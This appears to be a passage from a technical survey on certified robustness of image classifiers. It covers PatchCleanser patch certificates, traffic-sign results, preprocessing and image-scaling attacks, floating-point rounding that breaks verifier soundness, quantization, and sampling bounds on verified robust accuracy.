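At least one masked image is now free of the patch, but the system doesn't know which one. The attacker may control the predictions on all the others, so a simple majority vote would be unsafe. PatchCleanser resolves this with a second round:

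1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority. Keep that mask in place, add every mask from the set in turn, and classify the results. If all of these answers agree with the first answer under that mask, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

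The certificate requires the classifier to be correct on the clean image under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. With 36 masks there are 666 such pairs. If the condition holds, an attacker with one patch of the stated size cannot make the system return a wrong answer by any of the three routes:

- A unanimous wrong answer in the first round is impossible, because the mask that hides the patch gives the correct answer.
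- A wrong minority answer cannot pass the second round, because one of the added masks hides the patch and gives the correct answer.
- If the majority is wrong, the correct answer is in the minority. The mask that hides the patch leaves a clean image, so every second-round answer under it is correct, and the system returns the correct class before it reaches the third step.

As with any incomplete verifier, an image that fails this test may still be safe.

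PatchCleanser with a vision transformer certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Its accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the same network undefended. The best earlier defence certified 26.0% and had 54.6% accuracy on clean images. Much of the gain comes from PatchCleanser's ability to work with any classifier, since most earlier methods needed networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image.

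PatchCleanser took 0.67 seconds per image on one graphics processor. Using fewer masks cut this to 0.08 seconds, but the masks had to be larger and the certified share fell to 44.3%. An attacker can also slow the system down by causing a disagreement in the first round, which triggers the second and can bring the total to the full 666 runs. The paper also describes an alternative second round whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of masks, with the same certified accuracy but slightly lower clean accuracy.

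A system that can hand difficult cases to a person may only need to detect the patch. An earlier method of this type, Minority Reports, reached 74.3% in the same test at its most cautious setting. Detection is a weaker guarantee, because an attacker can trigger an alert every time and prevent the system from ever giving an answer.

### Other patch sizes, shapes and numbers

The operator has to choose the mask size before seeing the attack, and the proof fails if the patch is larger than expected. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) notes that band voting also depends on the patch size, and calls estimating that size the main challenge when it is unknown.

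Overestimating the patch size is safe but reduces the number of certificates. If the operator allows for a 64 × 64 patch instead of a 32 × 32 one, the certified share on ImageNet drops from 62.1% to 46.1%. For a 112 × 112 patch, a quarter of the picture, the share is 20.5%.

A certificate for a square patch also covers a round sticker that fits inside the square, because a mask that hides the square hides everything in it. Long, thin patches need other masks. Xiang and colleagues show that six mask shapes are enough to cover every rectangle with up to 1% of the pixels, from a nearly square one to a line across the whole picture. To handle several patches, the system uses every combination of that many masks. The table gives their results on the same 500 ImageNet images.

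| Patches the certificate covers | Certified share |
|---|---|
| One square with 1% of the pixels | 68.2% |
| Any one rectangle with up to 1% of the pixels | 49.8% |
| One square with 2% of the pixels | 63.2% |
| Two squares with 1% of the pixels each | 45.8% |

Two small patches are harder to certify against than one patch of the same total area, because the proof requires correct answers with four masks on the image instead of two.

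### Results from 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet with a 2% patch, 13.4 points more than PatchCleanser. It uses a single round of masking, with masks that overlap so that each possible patch is hidden by six of them. If the classifier's answers on the masked images disagree and one class appears exactly six times, the system returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority answer.

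The paper's theorems prove that enough masks hide the patch, but they don't prove that this voting rule returns the correct class. Suppose there are 100 masks and the six that hide the patch give the correct answer. The attacker designs the patch so that one of the other 94 masked images also gets the correct answer and the remaining 93 get the same wrong one. No class has exactly six votes, so the system returns the wrong answer by 93 votes to 7. A certificate has to prove that no patch can do this. Without that proof, the 75.5% is not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

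Certified accuracy also depends heavily on the kind of image. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels. A normally trained ResNet-50, a common image network, classified 96.1% of clean signs correctly, but PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of the signs.

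A small symbol in the centre distinguishes many signs from one another. On a smaller network, a single mask near the border caused an error rate of about 3%, while each of the four central masks caused one of 50% to 59%. Speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same with the digits hidden, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test was certified.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs covered by random pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, choosing central masks more often. The certified share for the ResNet-50 rose to 60.0%, and its accuracy on clean signs with the defence fell to 93.7%. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) had already improved PatchCleanser on ordinary photographs by training on masked images.

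They also placed an adversarial patch on each image. The network with the original PatchCleanser scored 74.6%, slightly below the 76.6% it scored undefended. After the new training, the defended network scored 85.7%. Its accuracy against the worst possible patch therefore lies between 60.0% and 85.7%, probably some way below 85.7%, because the attack targeted the undefended network. The results come from 2,000 images and one training run per network.

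Training cannot remove the problem entirely, because two signs of different classes may look identical once two masks are in place. The classifier must then assign both the same class, so PatchCleanser cannot certify both. The new training also pushes the network to rely on details away from the centre of the sign. If some of those details are accidental features of the photographs, PatchCleanser may certify a smaller share of signs from elsewhere.

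*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certified patch defences to classifiers that list several objects in one picture. Its certificates give lower bounds on precision (the share of listed objects that are in the picture) and recall (the share of objects in the picture that are listed).

### Object detectors

A car's camera captures a whole street, so an object detector first has to find the sign. An attacker can hide the sign from the detector, make it report a sign that isn't there, or make it misclassify a real sign. A certificate for the classifier covers only the last of these, and only if the detector still crops the same part of the image.

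Most patch defences for object detectors have no proof of robustness. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that attacks designed with knowledge of such a defence can substantially bypass it. Of the tested defences that detect or cut out the patch, only PAD was largely unaffected. Among the certified defences, DetectorGuard (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) provides a proof only against patches that hide an object, so the other two attacks need separate protection.

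Distance also matters more for a detector. A sticker that spans 10 pixels at 5 metres spans 20 pixels at 2.5 metres, so a certificate that limits patch size in pixels no longer applies to the sticker once the camera gets too close.

### A sticker on a real sign

The certificates for traffic signs cover any content inside one 20 × 20 pixel square, anywhere on a 128 × 128 pixel image. If the image is exactly as wide as a 60-centimetre sign, the square is about 9.4 centimetres wide. A square sticker rotated by 45° fits inside it only if its sides are at most 6.6 centimetres.

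The certificates also assume a single sticker. Eykholt and colleagues put several separate stickers on a stop sign in the attack that motivates much of this work. A one-patch certificate does not cover that attack unless all the stickers fit within one square. *Filtered-ViT* makes a similar objection about medical images, where artefacts may be irregular, overlap or appear in several places.

The assumption that everything outside the patch stays the same is the hardest to satisfy physically. A bright sticker can make the camera shorten its exposure, which darkens the whole picture. JPEG compression also spreads changes, because it processes an image in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and altering one pixel can affect its entire block. A patch 20 pixels wide can touch four blocks in a row, so after compression the altered area may be 32 pixels wide. The operator can allow for compression by certifying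 against a larger patch, but a change in exposure needs a certificate that covers brightness and a patch together.

All the patches in Saxena and colleagues' test were digital. The 2023 REAP benchmark is more realistic because it adds patches to photographs of real traffic signs and adjusts each patch to the sign's angle and lighting. REAP found that an attack's success in simpler simulations did not predict its success under these conditions, and that patches may be less of a threat than previously thought. Such a benchmark helps estimate how often known attacks succeed, but it tests the certificate's assumptions only if someone compares the rendered signs with photographs of real stickers.

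Xiang and colleagues certify only labelled test images and do not claim to guarantee the answer for an individual image in use. But their proof supports a more limited conclusion about a sign that may already carry a sticker. Suppose all 666 predictions under pairs of masks agree on "speed limit 80". If somebody produced the received image by altering one 20 × 20 square of a clean one, the clean image lies in the patch set around the received one, just as it would with a norm ball. The defended system would therefore have answered "speed limit 80" for the clean image too, so no sticker within the limits caused the answer.

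The limit may still not be 80, because the system may misread the clean sign or the sticker may be larger than the certificate covers.

An attacker can also prevent the agreement by changing just one of the 666 answers. The system still returns an answer, which may well be correct, but the operator has no certificate for it. *MRCert* (2026) addresses how to certify images that already carry a patch when they reach a deployed system.

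## Checking that the certified function is the deployed one

A certificate covers the function that the verifier analysed, which usually maps the network's input array to its scores. A deployed system also has an input pipeline that turns the scene into that array, and a processor that rounds as it computes the scores. If either differs from what the verifier assumed, a valid proof may not apply to the deployed system.

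Whether a ball at the network's input covers a change that entered earlier depends on how large the change can be when it reaches the network. If a stage multiplies the size of a change by at most $K$, a radius of $\varepsilon$ after that stage covers a radius of $\varepsilon/K$ before it.

### From the scene to the stored image

Dirt on the lens, poor focus and glare change large parts of the image, so a norm ball covers only very mild cases. Covering a change in the camera's position requires a geometric certificate.

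Random sensor noise can fall outside a certified norm ball even when it is small at each pixel. Suppose independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels is added to each value of a 224 × 224 colour image. That standard deviation is a quarter of an L-infinity radius of 8/255, but the image has 150,528 values, and the chance that the noise stays within 8 levels at all of them is less than 1 in 10,000. The L2 length of the noise is about 3 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, which is also more than a typical certified radius.

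When a camera brightens dark areas under the common sRGB standard, it multiplies changes in the darkest areas by almost 13 and changes near white by less than 0.5. A certificate with an L-infinity radius of 8/255 on the processed image therefore covers sensor changes of only about 0.6/255 in the darkest areas. Automatic exposure and white balance can change the whole picture, so their effects are harder to bound.

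Compression can also enlarge a change. JPEG stores each 8 × 8 block as 64 numbers, each rounded to a multiple of a fixed step. One of these numbers is eight times the block's average brightness, so with a step of 16, a common setting, the stored average can change only in jumps of 2 grey levels. If the average is just below a rounding threshold, raising one pixel by one level can raise all 64 pixels by 2 levels. This doubles the L-infinity size of the change and increases its L2 length from 1 level to 16. An L2 radius of 36/255 at the network's input covers such a change in five blocks but not in six, although changing one pixel in each of six blocks gives an original L2 length of only 2.4/255.

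### Resizing and cropping

Photographs usually have more pixels than the network accepts. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one source pixel for each output pixel and discards the rest. Shrinking an image from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side uses 50,176 of its 1,048,576 pixels, or 4.8%. Someone who controls those pixels controls the whole network input, but a person looking at the full-size image may still see the original picture because the other 95% of pixels can stay unchanged.

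This is the basis of image-scaling attacks. In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) credit Xiao and colleagues with the first such attacks and note that they don't depend on the learning algorithm. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) adds that they would succeed even against a network robust to adversarial examples. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) extends them to the imaging pipeline, so a threat model should also include the processing before the network's own resizing step.

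After nearest-neighbour resizing, an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 at the network's input covers changes of up to 8/255 in every source pixel, because copying a pixel doesn't enlarge a change. A scaling attack makes large changes to a few source pixels, which puts the resized image far outside the ball around the unattacked one. The system may then issue a valid certificate for the hidden picture that appears after resizing, so anyone reviewing its decisions should look at the resized image as well as the source image.

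Other resizing methods can have similar weaknesses. Bilinear interpolation averages the four nearest source pixels, so without extra smoothing it reads at most 19% of the pixels in this example. OpenCV and TensorFlow effectively use nearest-neighbour scaling when the factor is an odd whole number, according to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*. With a factor of 5, the sampling point falls exactly on the middle pixel of each 5 × 5 group, so that pixel gets all the weight. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) demonstrates an attack on TensorFlow's default settings.

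Bicubic interpolation gives some pixels negative weights, so it can enlarge small changes. A common version can multiply an L-infinity change by 1.56 at points halfway between pixels, so a change of 8/255 in the source image can become 12.5/255 after interpolation.

Averaging all the source pixels makes the attack much harder to hide. In the example, each output pixel would depend on about 21 source pixels, and an attacker would have to alter all of them to control it fully. Quiring and colleagues claim that their defence prevents every variant of the attack, but *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) reports that most existing scaling defences fail when an attacker targets the resizer and the network together. Protecting the resizer doesn't remove the network's own weaknesses, so the system also needs a robust network.

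If an object detector chooses the crop, a small change in the scene can move the crop by a pixel and shift the whole picture. As with the shifted edge earlier, a useful pixel-norm ball usually doesn't cover such a shift, so the system needs a certificate for shifts.

### Normalization and the units of the radius

Normalization subtracts an average from each pixel value and divides the result by a standard deviation. Only the division affects the size of a change. With a standard deviation of 0.225, a pixel change of $\delta$ becomes $\delta/0.225$, so $K$ is about 4.4.

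Suppose someone enters a radius of 8/255 into a verifier that works in normalized coordinates. The certificate then covers pixel changes of up to

$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.225 = \frac{1.8}{255}.$$

If a radius of $8/255$ is applied to inputs already divided by a standard deviation of 0.225, the certificate covers changes of only one level per value on an image with whole grey levels, although the user wanted eight. Covering eight levels requires a normalized radius of $8/(255 \times 0.225)$, or about 0.139. The same error reduces an L2 radius of 0.5 to about 0.11 on the original pixel scale. In randomized smoothing, it reduces both the noise and the certified radius by the same factor.

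Implausibly good results can reveal this mistake. If a ReLU network seems to reach 60% verified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the best recent result is about 35%, the most likely explanation is that the radius is actually close to 2/255.

Colour images are often normalized with a separate standard deviation for each channel. With the common values 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225, a normalized radius of 8/255 corresponds to a box in pixel space with half-widths of 1.83/255, 1.79/255 and 1.80/255. The largest L-infinity ball inside this box has a radius of 1.79/255.

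When inputs are normalized, the limits on legal pixel values must be normalized too. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, define their ball on pixel values and keep only the images whose values lie between 0 and 1. With a mean of 0.406 and a standard deviation of 0.225, that range becomes −1.80 to 2.64. A verifier that still uses 0 and 1 leaves out real images. For a dark pixel with a normalized value of −1 and a radius of 0.139, the ball covers only values from −1.139 to −0.861, all of them below 0. The verifier then has no inputs to check, so the proof succeeds for any network.

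Trying to certify two images that the network assigns to different classes, both at an L-infinity radius of 0.5 in pixel units, can catch both errors. Both balls contain the uniformly grey image, so at most one certificate can be correct. If the verifier certifies both images, the units or the limits are probably wrong.

### Rounding and the order of operations

Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Take

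$$16{,}777{,}216 + 1 - 16{,}777{,}216.$$

32-bit floating-point arithmetic cannot represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, and subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0. If the computer subtracts first and adds the 1 last, the result is 1. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, both orders give 1.

A network's score is a sum of many products, which a graphics processor splits into parts and computes in parallel. The split, and therefore the rounding error, can change with the hardware, the software library or the number of images in a batch. The resulting differences in the score are usually tiny, but they can change the predicted class when the margin is close to zero.

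Jia and Rinard tested whether this could invalidate certificates from MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They trained one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 network and ran each with five implementations of the convolutional layers, all available in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. They took 32 certified images from each dataset and darkened each one until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then looked for a misclassified image inside each certified ball, which had an L-infinity radius of 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

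They found one in 82 of 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. The rate depended heavily on the implementation. They found one in half of the cases where they used Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, and these made up 32 of the 82.

These false certificates are for the darkened images, which the search was designed to bring to the edge of what MIPVerify could certify. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Its bounds were loose enough to absorb the rounding error here. Loose bounds don't always suffice, though, because Jia and Rinard made CROWN fail by building a network for that purpose.

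Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found false certificates around unmodified test images. For each image, they found an adversarial example, then ran a verifier on the image with the radius set to the exact distance of that example. β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images for a very small network that distinguishes the digit 0 from 1. A mixed-integer verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images for an ordinary network with 100 hidden nodes that classifies all ten digits.

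The distance from each input to its adversarial example was measured in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so some of the examples may lie just outside the certified radius. In similar tests on linear classifiers, the highest attack success rate fell from 23% to 0.16% when the true distance had to be within the radius. The attacks on neural networks did not include this stricter test.

Jia and Rinard warn that certifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 gives no guarantee, because the size of the rounding error depends on the network. Jin and colleagues show that even subtracting 0.1 from the radius can be too little. With very large inputs, the rounding error in one linear classifier's certified radius reached about 1,000.

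One recommended fix is rounded interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges, as IBP does, and always rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. This gives a range for the radius, and the lower end is safe to report. On random linear classifiers, this method reduced the attack's success rate from about 50% to zero.

### When the verifier and the deployed system compute differently

Careful rounding inside the verifier solves only part of the problem. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for the numbers that the deployed system computes. The paper proves that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness.

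Researchers have manipulated networks to behave differently in different computing environments. One network classified 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another scored 0.11% on a graphics processor that received one image at a time and 98.11% when the same processor received ten at a time. Accuracy tests run only in the environment where the network performed well would have missed the problem.

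Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. All ten configurations missed the manipulation that depended on precision. Of the three manipulations that depended on the order of operations, all ten caught the easiest, four caught the intermediate one, and none caught the hardest. The researchers attribute those four detections to luck.

One could object that an operator with a fixed environment might never see the hardest network fail, since its harmful behaviour did not appear in any of the eight environments the team tried. Szász and colleagues reply that a verifier should cover every possible order of operations, because it is very hard to list the orders a complex system may use. The precision result is harder to dismiss, since developers often verify in 64-bit arithmetic and deploy in 32-bit.

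The team designed these networks to behave differently after deployment, so the finding doesn't show how often ordinary networks do. The finding matters most to someone who receives a network from an untrusted supplier and relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept it.

The proofs by Szász and colleagues also point to a remedy. Interval bounds are practically sound if the deployed system always uses the same order of operations and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. To ensure this, the operator must fix the hardware, libraries and batch size, and give up any faster routines that change the order unpredictably. If the order can vary, the verifier must find the order that gives the lowest result. Sorting the numbers by size does not always find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard.

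### Adding rounding error to the margin

The Lipschitz margin check can include rounding explicitly. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) starts with a certifier that is formally proved correct and calculates without rounding, but the proof assumes that the network also computes exactly. Murray found false certificates for all three of the certifier's original networks. The radii of these false certificates were too small to matter in practice in 32-bit arithmetic, but large enough to matter in 16-bit formats.

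The solution, published in March 2026, is to require a larger margin. If $\hat m$ is the margin that the deployed network computes at $x$ and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the exact margin, the condition for each rival class is

$$\hat m - L\varepsilon - E_{\text{centre}} - E_{\text{ball}} > 0.$$

$E_{\text{centre}}$ bounds the rounding error at $x$, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ bounds it at every other input in the ball. Suppose the margin is 1, $L$ is 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.45. This leaves $1 - 2 \times 0.45 = 0.1$ for the two errors combined, so the certificate holds if each error is at most 0.03 but fails if each could be 0.06. A separate check ensures that no number in the calculation becomes too large for the number format.

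The new condition rejected every false certificate in Murray's test collection. The table shows its downside on 10,000 test images per dataset in 32-bit arithmetic. The percentages include images whose wrong classification is stable.

| Images | L2 radius | Certified if the network computes exactly | Certified with rounding included | Average increase in required margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 4% |
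| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 109% |

The check took at most 1.4 milliseconds per image, so its main drawback is the loss of certificates. It loses many more on CIFAR-10, whose images have about four times as many values as those in the other two datasets, because the rounding bound grows with the length of each sum.

Before deployment, developers can recover some of the loss by running each test image in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, because the difference gives a much tighter value for $E_{\text{centre}}$. With this method, verified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 35.95% to 25.57%. The method can't tighten $E_{\text{ball}}$, because nobody can run every input in the ball.

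The condition certified no test images in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray also limits the theory to fully connected ReLU networks and standard rounding. Extending it to convolutions, or to processors that combine several operations into one, needs further work.

### Rounding in randomized smoothing

Smoothing has an additional problem. Its proof assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, but when a computer adds noise to a pixel value, rounding limits the results to a set that depends on the original value. A classifier can use this dependence to distinguish two images that should look almost the same under noise.

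Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier for a single pixel. The standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around the value 210/255, but at 0, only 0.82 away, the smoothed classifier predicted the other class. Their two-class classifier for CIFAR-10 images was certified at an L2 radius of 3 on all 1,000 test images, but every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

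Like the manipulated networks, these classifiers were deliberately constructed. Voráček and Hein found no substantial difference between standard and rounding-safe certificates on the ordinary classifiers they tested. But they warn that a dishonest company could use the weakness to fake certificates on a test set it knows in advance.

The remedy is to draw each noisy pixel directly as a whole grey level, using exact probabilities, instead of adding floating-point noise. The range of levels extends below black and above white so that the noise still fits. In the single-pixel example, this lowers the certified radius to 0.6, safely below 0.82.

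The remedy adds little computing time for images when the same noise is reused. With $\sigma = 0.5$, both procedures certified 50.2% of 500 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5. The time per image rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds with reused noise, and to 31.70 seconds with fresh noise for every image. Reusing the noise makes errors on different images dependent, but the Bonferroni correction remains valid. Voráček and Hein describe extending the remedy to inputs that don't come in fixed steps as more involved.

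### Certifying the pipeline together with the network

Including preprocessing in the certified function is the most direct way to avoid errors between stages. Normalization and most resizing methods are linear, so developers can add them to the network as extra layers and state the ball in the original image's pixel units. A verifier that supports linear layers can then handle the whole function.

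How difficult it is to include preprocessing in the certificate depends on the verification method. A 1,024 × 1,024 colour image has about 3.1 million values, 21 times as many as the resized version, so a verifier that tracks every input needs much more memory. JPEG compression is harder to include because its rounding makes the output jump, which verifiers for ReLU networks don't normally support. If the camera's internal processing is secret, the certificate can cover only the steps from the stored file onward.

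Randomized smoothing treats the base classifier as a black box, so the classifier can include compression, resizing and normalization. The deployed system has to add the noise before these steps and repeat them for each noisy copy. With 100,000 copies per certificate, even a fast resizing step takes substantial time in total.

### Quantization, integer networks and compilation

Developers often quantize a network before deployment, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory and time. Quantization can invalidate a certificate without changing the network's predictions on test images.

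Quantization can invalidate a certificate without changing the predicted class. Suppose it rounds the coefficients of the linear classifier with margin $3a + 4b - 5$ to multiples of 1.3, so the margin becomes $2.6a + 3.9b - 5.2$. At the point (1, 1.5), the margin falls from 4 to 3.25 and the predicted class stays the same, but the L-infinity radius falls from 4/7, about 0.57, to 3.25/6.5 = 0.5. A certificate at radius 0.55 therefore holds for the original classifier but not the quantized one. Lowering both coordinates by 0.55 gives a margin of 0.15 before quantization and −0.325 afterwards.

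The verifier therefore has to analyse the quantized network and support its arithmetic. Jin and colleagues cite research showing that verifiers designed for floating-point networks do not necessarily work on quantized ones.

Networks that use only integers avoid the problem with the order of additions, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the numbers stay within the available range. A verifier can then model exactly what the processor computes. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, as another way to get practically sound verification, because its rounding error has a known limit.

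The main drawback is that fewer tools and training methods are available. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied robust training and verification much less for quantized networks than for ordinary ones. Voráček and Hein point out that one integer-only smoothing method doesn't cover some modern architectures, such as transformers, and that its certificates are approximate because they still rely on a formula for continuous noise.

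Compilation can also change the function. A compiler converts the network into code for a particular processor, and may merge layers, lower the precision or choose a different convolution method. Developers should repeat these checks after every quantization, compilation or library update:

1. Run stored camera images through the deployed pipeline, save the arrays that enter the network, and compare them with the arrays that the verifier used.
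2. Run the verifier on the final weights, with the radius in pixel units.
3. Confirm that the precision, hardware, libraries and batch size match the verifier's assumptions.
4. Run known counterexamples and images with small margins on the deployed system, and compare the scores with the verifier's.

A small difference in the first check doesn't always invalidate a certificate. If the two arrays differ by at most 1/255 and the L-infinity radius is 8/255 in the same units, the deployed array lies inside the certified ball. The certificate still covers changes of up to 7/255 around it, provided the network's arithmetic matches. A larger difference may come from a different resizing method or from colour channels in the wrong order, and the developer should correct it before running the verifier again.

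## Drawing conclusions about inputs that were not certified

Almost every input a deployed classifier receives is new, and a certificate for one input covers only its very close neighbours. A large sample of certificates lets users estimate the classifier's average robustness on new inputs, but to draw a conclusion about one particular new input, they usually have to run the verifier on it.

### Inherited radii

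Suppose an input $x$ has a certificate of radius $R$, and another input $y$ is at distance $r < R$ from $x$. The certificate covers $y$, so the model assigns $y$ the same class as $x$. Any point within $R - r$ of $y$ is within $r + (R - r) = R$ of $x$, so the model assigns it that class too. This certifies $y$ with a radius of at least $R - r$ without running the verifier again.

The linear classifier from the first section has an L2 radius of 0.8 at (1, 1.5), so the points (0.7, 1.1) and (1.3, 1.9), each 0.5 away, inherit a radius of 0.3. The inherited radius allows for the worst case, in which the new point lies directly toward the boundary. This is true of (0.7, 1.1), where the margin is 1.5 and the exact radius is also 1.5/5 = 0.3. The exact radius at (1.3, 1.9) is 1.3 because that point lies on the side away from the boundary.

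The certificate establishes nothing about points further than $R$ from the certified input. The points (0.46, 0.78) and (1.54, 2.22) are both 0.9 from (1, 1.5), but the classifier changes its answer at only one of them.

Two certified balls that share a point must have the same class, because the network assigns the shared point only one class. Certified inputs of different classes must therefore be further apart than the sum of their radii. This is a quick way to check a file of certificates for one network and one norm. If an image classified as 3 has an L2 radius of 0.5, an image classified as 8 has a radius of 0.6, and the two are 1.0 apart, at least one of the certificates is false.

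New images rarely fall inside the certified ball around an earlier image. Two MNIST digits can be almost 1 apart in L-infinity if their strokes differ at a single pixel, which is more than three times the customary radius of 0.3. The unusually close 7 and 9 mentioned earlier are still 3.21 apart in L2, more than six times a radius of 0.5. Yang and colleagues found that images of different classes were much further apart than the usual radii on all four of their datasets. Even a second photograph of the same scene may fall outside the ball, because ordinary sensor noise can exceed an L-infinity radius of 8/255 at some pixel in a large image.

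A radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the data are spread out. Cullen and colleagues point out that a ball of radius 2 might contain every other sample in a dataset or none of them.

### Covering the input space

Certifying more inputs cannot, in practice, cover the whole input space. An MNIST image is a point in a 784-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. An L-infinity ball of radius 0.3 is a smaller cube with sides of 0.6, so its volume is $0.6^{784}$, or about $10^{-174}$. Covering the large cube therefore takes at least about $10^{174}$ balls.

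The number of balls needed to cover the large cube is even higher, at $2^{784}$ or about $10^{236}$, because the cube has $2^{784}$ corners and a ball with sides of 0.6 can contain only one of them. If all 70,000 MNIST images had certificates at this radius, their balls would fill at most about $10^{-169}$ of the cube. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, covering the cube would take at least about $10^{3694}$ balls, based on volume alone.

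Even unlimited computing power could not certify every input, because a classifier that predicts more than one class has a decision boundary, and no certified ball can contain a boundary point.

Volume is a poor measure of how well a digit classifier will work in use, because nearly all of the cube consists of images that look like random static, which the classifier will never receive. The useful measure is the share of realistic inputs that it handles correctly and stably.

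### Estimating accuracy on new inputs

Verified robust accuracy measures this share. Suppose inputs come from some distribution, and an attacker can change each one by up to $\varepsilon$ in the stated norm. Mangal and colleagues prove that, whatever changes the attacker chooses, the classifier's expected accuracy on the altered inputs is at least its verified robust accuracy on the originals.

When the classifier is correct and certified on an input, the certificate ensures that the attack leaves the answer unchanged. The theorem assumes that the true class stays the same too, so the answer is still correct. Accuracy under attack therefore cannot fall below the share of inputs on which the classifier is both correct and certified, even if the attacker makes it fail on every other input.

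The theorem assumes that inputs with different true classes are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart and that the true class is constant within $\varepsilon$ of every input. The proof uses only the second assumption, which implies the first. If two inputs with different true classes were less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, their midpoint would be within $\varepsilon$ of both and would have to belong to both classes, which is impossible.

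Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits show that these assumptions, which Mangal and colleagues call mild, fail for MNIST at large radii. When the true class can change inside the ball, verified robust accuracy is a lower bound only on how often the network keeps predicting the label that was correct for the original input.

The attacker must also take the inputs as they are drawn from the distribution, so the theorem does not cover the test set attack.

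In practice, developers measure verified robust accuracy on a sample and have to allow for sampling error. Mangal and colleagues suggest standard results such as Hoeffding's inequality. For $n$ independent inputs and an error probability of $\alpha$, the true value is at least

$$\text{measured value} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

At 99% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.01. A measured value of 64% on 10,000 inputs supports a claim of at least 62.5%, while the same result on 500 inputs supports only 57.2%. If developers test several networks on the same sample and keep the best, they need a larger deduction, because the best result may be partly due to luck. For $k$ networks, replacing $\ln(1/\alpha)$ with $\ln(k/\alpha)$ is enough.

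| Inputs in the sample | Deduction for one network (percentage points) | Deduction for the best of 100 networks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.2 | 21.5 |
| 500 | 6.8 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose lower bound when the measured value is close to 100%. If all 500 inputs are correct and certified, the bound is 93.2%, while the exact binomial calculation gives 99.1%. With randomized smoothing, the user must also allow for the error probability of each certificate.

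These figures assume that the inputs are independent and were not used in training. Ten thousand video frames from 20 car journeys may carry little more information than 20 separate images, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

### When the inputs or the weights change

The estimate applies only to the distribution that the sample came from. Suppose a network has a verified robust accuracy of 64% in clear weather, but 30% of the images it receives in use show snow. In the worst case, the network classifies none of the snowy images both correctly and with a certificate, and its overall verified robust accuracy drops to 0.7 × 64% ≈ 45%. Only a test on snowy images can narrow the range of possible values.

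An operator who certifies inputs as they arrive can look for a change in the inputs without labels. If 70% of 10,000 test images received a certificate but only 60% of 10,000 live images do, the gap is too large to be explained by sampling error. A different camera, a change in the scenes or an attack might explain it. A steady share is less informative, because wrong answers can also have certificates.

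Retraining produces a different network, so every input needs a new proof even if the training data stay the same. Le and Cao measured how much the results can change. They trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that controls the random choices in training, and stopped training each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They ran αβ-CROWN on the same 100 test images for every network, with a limit of five minutes per proof.

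At an L-infinity radius of 0.007, αβ-CROWN certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. The best and worst networks were 83 points apart. Yet their ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, so testing it would not have revealed the difference.

They repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. The standard deviation ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the radius.

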